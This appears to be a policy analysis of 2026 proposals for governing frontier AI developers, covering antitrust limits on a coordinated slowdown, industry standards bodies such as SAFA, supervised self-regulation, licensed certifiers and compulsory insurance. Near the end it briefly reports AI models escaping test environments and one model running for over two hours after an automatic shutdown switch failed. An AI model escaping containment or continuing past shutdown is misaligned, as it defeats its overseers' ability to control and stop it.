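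By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Lehane was probably still right that companies can discuss safety without a waiver, but they may well need one to agree on how fast to develop AI.

### Useful restraint or a cartel?

Uncertainty about the law may discourage careful companies from cooperating. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some arrangements as legally safe. The Justice Department (2026) and the FTC began a joint inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 but had issued none by July. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to stay out of an agreement that could save lives, because joining could lead to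 a claim for triple damages.

On the other side, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Steel pipe makers also made a safety argument that protected their sales. AI companies would save money if they all spent less on the race, and would gain even more if new competitors had to pass tests designed by the established firms.

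Companies that sincerely fear a catastrophe can still form a cartel, because the same agreement could reduce danger and raise profits. The terms of the agreement are better evidence of a cartel than the companies' motives. A safety agreement should restrict only the dangerous work, end when the danger is under control, and let an outsider decide whether a model has passed its safety tests. It should not require the companies to discuss prices or customers, because those are not safety matters.

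### What could make an agreement lawful

Congress could pass an exemption, which would bind courts and so protect companies from private lawsuits as well as from the government. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow one that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy their models. In September a source told Bloomberg that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. As described, it would cover warnings but not an agreement to slow down. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed any exemption, partly because technology might soon make Congress's rules obsolete.

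Many of them preferred a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched these letters in July 2026. Applicants must disclose "all relevant data", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, so officials would also get a close look at the proposed agreement. But a letter does not stop customers or state governments from suing, and the department can change its mind. Within a month of the relaunch, it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter would suit a plan to share warnings better than a promise on which a company had staked billions of dollars.

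An association that punishes its members would have stronger protection from competition law if the government supervised it. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their telephone links to a Texas broker and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court accepted that the exchange needed some freedom from competition law to carry out its duties under the securities laws. But it held the exchange liable because those laws did not justify punishing the broker without giving him notice and a hearing. An AI association could ask Congress for legal authority to discipline members, with fair hearings and a public agency to review its rules and penalties.

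That agency would probably not be the Justice Department. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in September that its staff were prosecutors and would not try to regulate AI (Halk TV, *Dev isimlerin uyarılarını dinlemeyecekler*). The department said again in December that it would not be a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

The government could also impose the slowdown by law, as in the last version of coordinated pausing. The companies would not need an exemption to obey such a law, and American competition law already allows them to lobby for it together.

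## Could the industry bodies proposed in 2026 enforce their rules?

Most people who proposed an industry body for AI in 2026 wanted a public agency to supervise it. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning by September, would have no such supervisor.

### How the plans lost their supervisor

In April, Mark Thomas of Harvard Law School proposed a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for AI, modelled on FINRA. Congress would make every frontier developer join, and a federal agency would have the final say over rules and penalties. In Thomas's example, a company's new model scores above a set level on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, so the company must submit the results of further tests before releasing it. If the company released the model anyway, the SRO could suspend it and impose a fine. If the SRO did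 nothing, the agency could sue.

In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. But Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described the audits FARO would verify as voluntary, whereas brokers cannot refuse a FINRA examination. The same month, Dario Amodei called for stricter oversight by a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

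The companies also had a commercial reason to want settled rules, since a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model would rather know in advance what it must do to sell it. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

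Demis Hassabis published his own plan on 14 July. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would fund a standards body backed by Washington, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. The body would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis added that the body could do more if the danger grew, including coordinating a slowdown.

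Three days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The new regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, but few other details became public.

The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but 李 reports that the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The three companies had been holding working-group meetings since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Sam Altman said the leading labs had to set up a standards body even without government support.

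The companies could therefore still write standards, as planned, but they lost compulsory membership and legally enforceable penalties, which only a government could impose.

### What Amodei's essay added

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, went beyond standards and asked companies to improve their models more slowly. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) lists his reasons, which included the Hugging Face break-in, the harm that swarms of misaligned AI agents might do, and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. He proposed three steps:

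1. Outside evaluators get permanent access to each company to verify its safety measures.
2. Frontier companies agree on common safety standards.
3. Democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate with one another.

Anthropic promised to take the first step alone, by giving evaluators the same access as its employees.

Permanent access would fill a serious gap in Hassabis's plan. A review in the 30 days before release may come too late to prevent an accident during testing, like the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator already inside the company could notice that a test environment was insecure, or that the company was training faster than it had agreed.

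Detecting a breach is useful only if there are consequences for the company. Amodei's three steps, as Fladgate describes them, include no penalty for a company that ignores its evaluators, and an evaluator that the company can dismiss may hesitate to report embarrassing findings. Musk suggested that competing labs test one another's models instead. Rivals would have good reason to look for faults, but they would also see unreleased products and might exaggerate what they found.

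### Where SAFA stood in December

SAFA (a provisional name) was still a plan in early December 2026, with no confirmed launch. When The Information revealed it on 24 September, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The planners were considering candidates with ties to both American parties, including Sriram Krishnan, who had advised President Trump on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who had run President Biden's science office. Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluator METR, was a possible scientific adviser. But 李 reports that the planners had not formally approached everyone on the list.

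SAFA would set standards for tests, incident reports and auditors, and work out how each company should carry out the safety promises it had already made. This could be valuable, since many of those promises are too vague for anyone to show that a company has broken them. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but people in the industry doubted that it had the money and expertise to examine the newest models thoroughly, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

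SAFA's planners had set out no enforcement powers, but a private body can have some without the government's help. It could name companies that failed a test, or withdraw its approval from auditors who were too lenient. Publicity would hurt a company most if its customers cared about the results. If banks and hospitals bought only models that met SAFA's standards, a company whose models fell short would lose sales, much as chemical distributors expelled by their association lost suppliers.

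The companies that signed the White House accord must each hire an auditor by 31 December, probably before SAFA can certify any. A company that has already chosen a friendly auditor would then have to be willing to replace it.

### Competing certifiers and compulsory insurance

Two other designs are meant to make companies want strict inspection. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House, proposed in 2025 that governments license private bodies to certify frontier developers. Joining one would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

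Competing certifiers could adopt new tests quickly, but a certifier that needed developers' fees might attract developers by being lenient. Under a safeguard Thomas describes, the government could withdraw a certifier's licence if one member's safety failure showed that the certifier was lax, and all its other members would then lose their legal protection. Companies would therefore have a reason to choose a strict certifier and to watch their fellow members.

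This threat would be weak if a certifier had only two or three members, because few companies would be watching each other. If it had dozens, a government might be reluctant to punish them all for one company's mistake. Protection from lawsuits is also least attractive where the danger is greatest, because a company that a catastrophe would bankrupt has little to gain from it. A California bill, SB 813, would create a similar system of licensed verifiers, and Thomas objects that it too would let a careless company stay out.

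Mandatory insurance could deal with the problem of bankruptcy. Suppose a new model carries a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident costing $50 billion, which is an expected loss of $50 million. A company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. A safety measure that costs $15 million and halves the risk would save the company only $5 million, so the company would skip it. If the law required the company to buy full insurance at a price that reflected the risk, the measure would cut its premium by $25 million, so the company would adopt it.

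Trout's proposed insurer, owned jointly by AI developers, would become a form of regulation if the law required every developer to buy cover from it. But sharing losses would weaken each developer's incentive to take precautions. If five members split every claim equally, the company that took the $15 million precaution would again save only $5 million, while the other four shared the remaining $20 million in savings. To avoid this, the insurer would have to charge each member for its own risk or make precautions a condition of cover. There are no records of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, so it would probably have to rely on conditions, which would be safety rules written by its engineers.

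A small insurer would also struggle to pay large claims. If each of the five members released one such model a year, the insurer would collect $250 million in annual premiums, and a single $50 billion claim would use up 200 years of them. Thomas points out that private insurers cover nuclear plants for only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. American law requires all reactor operators to contribute after a larger accident, and an AI insurer would need its members or the government to promise similar support.

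Insurers have a mixed record in the related field of computer security. According to Thomas, they failed for decades to make their customers' systems more secure. They have recently had more success by insisting on familiar precautions, such as installing software updates promptly. That approach could help with an AI company's ordinary security, but there are not yet familiar precautions for controlling a model more capable than its developers.

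### What each body could do to a company

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements by five large developers and found varied proposals without clear rules. Most plans proposed in 2026 were vaguest about enforcement.

| Design | Who must join | Who inspects | Penalty | Who can overrule it | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
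| Thomas's supervised SRO | Every American frontier developer | Its own staff | Extra tests or monitoring; the supervisor can fine a company or suspend a model | A federal agency, then the courts | Foreign and open models need clearance before American firms can offer them |
| Google's FARO | Unclear; audits are voluntary | Independent auditors | Not set out | A federal agency | Its rules would cover foreign models |
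| Hassabis's body | Nobody at first | The body itself | None at first; later, no release in the United States | The US government | Its rules would cover foreign and open models |
| SAFA | Nobody | Outside auditors, perhaps its own staff | Not set out | No public authority | Meta and many open developers escape the first evaluations |
| Licensed certifiers | Nobody | The certifier a company chooses | Loss of legal protection | The government that licenses certifiers | They stay exposed to lawsuits |
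| Compulsory mutual insurance | Every developer the law covers | The insurer | Higher premiums or loss of cover | Insurance regulators and courts | They cannot operate legally without cover |

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the fullest account of how an industry body could punish a member. The body's staff would audit a company's work from selecting training data to monitoring released models. They would also test models the company used only internally. If they found a likely violation, they would first try to settle it by getting the company to fix the problem. A company that disagreed could ask for a formal decision and appeal it to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court.

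The SRO would impose minor penalties, such as stricter monitoring of a repeat offender, while the agency would handle violations serious enough for a large fine or the suspension of a model. This division resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. Models would also have to pass safety tests before deployment, so the SRO could act before a dangerous model was released.

Inspection on this scale would be expensive. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so 100 of them would cost $100 million, nearly as much as the nuclear industry's INPO spends in total. He would raise the money through a levy on companies that supply computing power, so no single AI company could threaten to withhold the inspectors' salaries. A levy of 0.1 per cent would cover the $100 million for every $100 billion that those suppliers' customers spent.

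Thomas would also make safety staff partly independent of their employers. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who would meet as a committee and could report emerging dangers directly to the SRO's board. The SRO could require officers to hold a licence before they signed off on a model's safety tests. This resembles the narrow licensing scheme that might have helped the Challenger engineers, with the advantage that an industry body would already exist to issue the licence.

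### Companies that stay outside

A law that made membership compulsory could easily include a company the size of Meta. Thomas would start with every developer that has trained a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level that only a handful of models had reached. Under SAFA, Meta could decline to join and win customers while its competitors waited for their models to be tested. 李 reports that SAFA's standards might apply to Meta later if its models became capable enough, but those standards cannot bind Meta unless it agrees to them.

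An SRO cannot suspend an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, once thousands of people have copies. Thomas would therefore regulate the businesses that offer such models to others. The supervising agency would keep a register of models that had passed its tests. Businesses could use only those models and would have to declare, under threat of penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards. A bank would probably follow these rules, but a criminal running a model on his own computers would not.

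Hassabis wants his standards to apply to every frontier model, wherever it comes from, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to its tests. Thomas would bar American cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model until the SRO had certified it. Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances needed for some tests.

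This could keep an untested Chinese model out of most American offices, but it would not slow that model's development in China or stop other countries from buying it. American companies that delayed their own models would still lose foreign customers, so they would have a reason to oppose long delays. In the long run, Google would like each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. That would require governments to trust one another's tests, as would Amodei's third step.

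### Would the companies control their own regulator?

A body can favour its founders through the subjects it covers as well as its verdicts. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google's proposal limits its new regulator to the most advanced models and leaves most other harms to existing law. Google thus helps decide which problems deserve special attention. A narrow remit is defensible because testing for biological weapons requires skills that few regulators have, but the companies should not decide whether to widen it.

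Thomas relies mainly on the board to prevent capture. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, so neither group could choose independent members alone. In April he wanted every company to have a seat, but by July he preferred that the companies elect a few representatives, which would make it harder for one company to push through a rule that hurt only its rivals.

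These rules would help, but requiring approval from both sides could also favour candidates who had never offended the industry. Thomas expects companies to support enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinised. That is plausible when a rule burdens one company more than another, but less so when leniency would benefit them all, as it did for the Nasdaq dealers. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, so outsiders could watch it easily, but its members could also coordinate easily.

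Small competitors worry that the body would shut them out. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to train, so the cost of following the rules would hardly matter. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic projects. These replies are fairly strong for a rule about testing, but delay can also hurt a company. David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety leader, told the Los Angeles Times that the time between model generations is "measured in weeks". A 30-day review could use up much of the time before rivals caught up with a new company's model. A queue at the testing body would lengthen the delay, which a large company with several products could withstand more easily.

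The decision about which models count as "frontier" is especially open to abuse. Members who set the threshold could place it just low enough to burden a challenger or just high enough to exempt themselves. Thomas would leave this decision to the supervising agency, but SAFA would have no supervisor and expects to set the criteria itself.

### Can a private body exercise public power?

A private association may set conditions for its own members without raising a constitutional question, but one arises when Congress makes everyone obey the association. FINRA's attempt to expel a broker showed that courts may then require public officials to keep the final authority, even over a single penalty.

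For this reason, Thomas would require the agency to approve every SRO rule before it took effect. The agency could also ask the SRO for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. In April, he proposed that the SRO itself could suspend a model and impose fines with the force of federal law, but his July design leaves the heaviest penalties to the agency. That is safer legally, but there may be little time to act in an emergency, so the agency would need staff who could confirm within hours that a release had to stop.

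The agency's control also exposes the SRO to political interference. Thomas notes that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will. He therefore relies on the SRO's board for independence, because the president could not remove its members. But the president could still have the agency reject strict rules. Thomas would require the agency to give reasons and let courts review them, which might slow interference without preventing it.

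SAFA avoids the constitutional objection because it has no public power. It would face the objection only if the government required companies to follow SAFA's rules.

### Would a voluntary body take the place of a law?

Companies may find it easier to oppose legislation once they can point to their own industry body. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions mainly to answer public concern. The oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety is a discouraging precedent.

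A stronger body could displace laws too. Thomas thinks Congress might create a supervised SRO as part of a deal to replace state rules with federal ones. The public would gain binding national rules but could lose California's requirement that developers follow their published safety frameworks. If the new body proved weak, the states could no longer make up for it.

The best reply is that a voluntary body can help prepare for a compulsory one. Hassabis intended this from the start, since companies and testers could learn which tests worked before a law required them. Thomas suggests a route that does not need Congress at first. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which allows some voluntary agreements between competitors, to protect the companies from antitrust claims while they organised. CAISI could approve the body's testing guidelines, and the government could buy AI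 only from companies that followed them.

SAFA would then have a real penalty, the loss of federal contracts, but a company with few of them could ignore it. SAFA would also need the president's support. Trump dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as a "hoax" in September, and his officials had already let one plan for a regulator stall.

### Meta's case against a common body

Meta opposes letting any outside body, public or private, govern the industry, and says each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Zuckerberg argues that AI companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. If he is right, a common body would add cost and delay, and might lead every company to rely on the same flawed test.

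This argument gained some support at the end of September, when OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns, although no association had ordered it to. The chemical industry's accident record likewise suggests that companies take precautions against harm that would also seriously damage them.

But Fladgate also describes accidents that those incentives failed to prevent. Besides the escapes from test environments, an automatic shutdown switch failed on 20 September, and the model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it. A company may lose far less from such an accident than the public does.

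A company can also remain responsible for its products while someone else inspects them. FINRA examines brokers, for example, but they must still supervise their own staff. Meta accepted a limited form of outside inspection when it signed the White House accord and agreed to hire an outside auditor. It still objects to a common standard. Without one, an auditor can check whether Meta's controls work as intended but cannot require them to be as strict as its competitors'.
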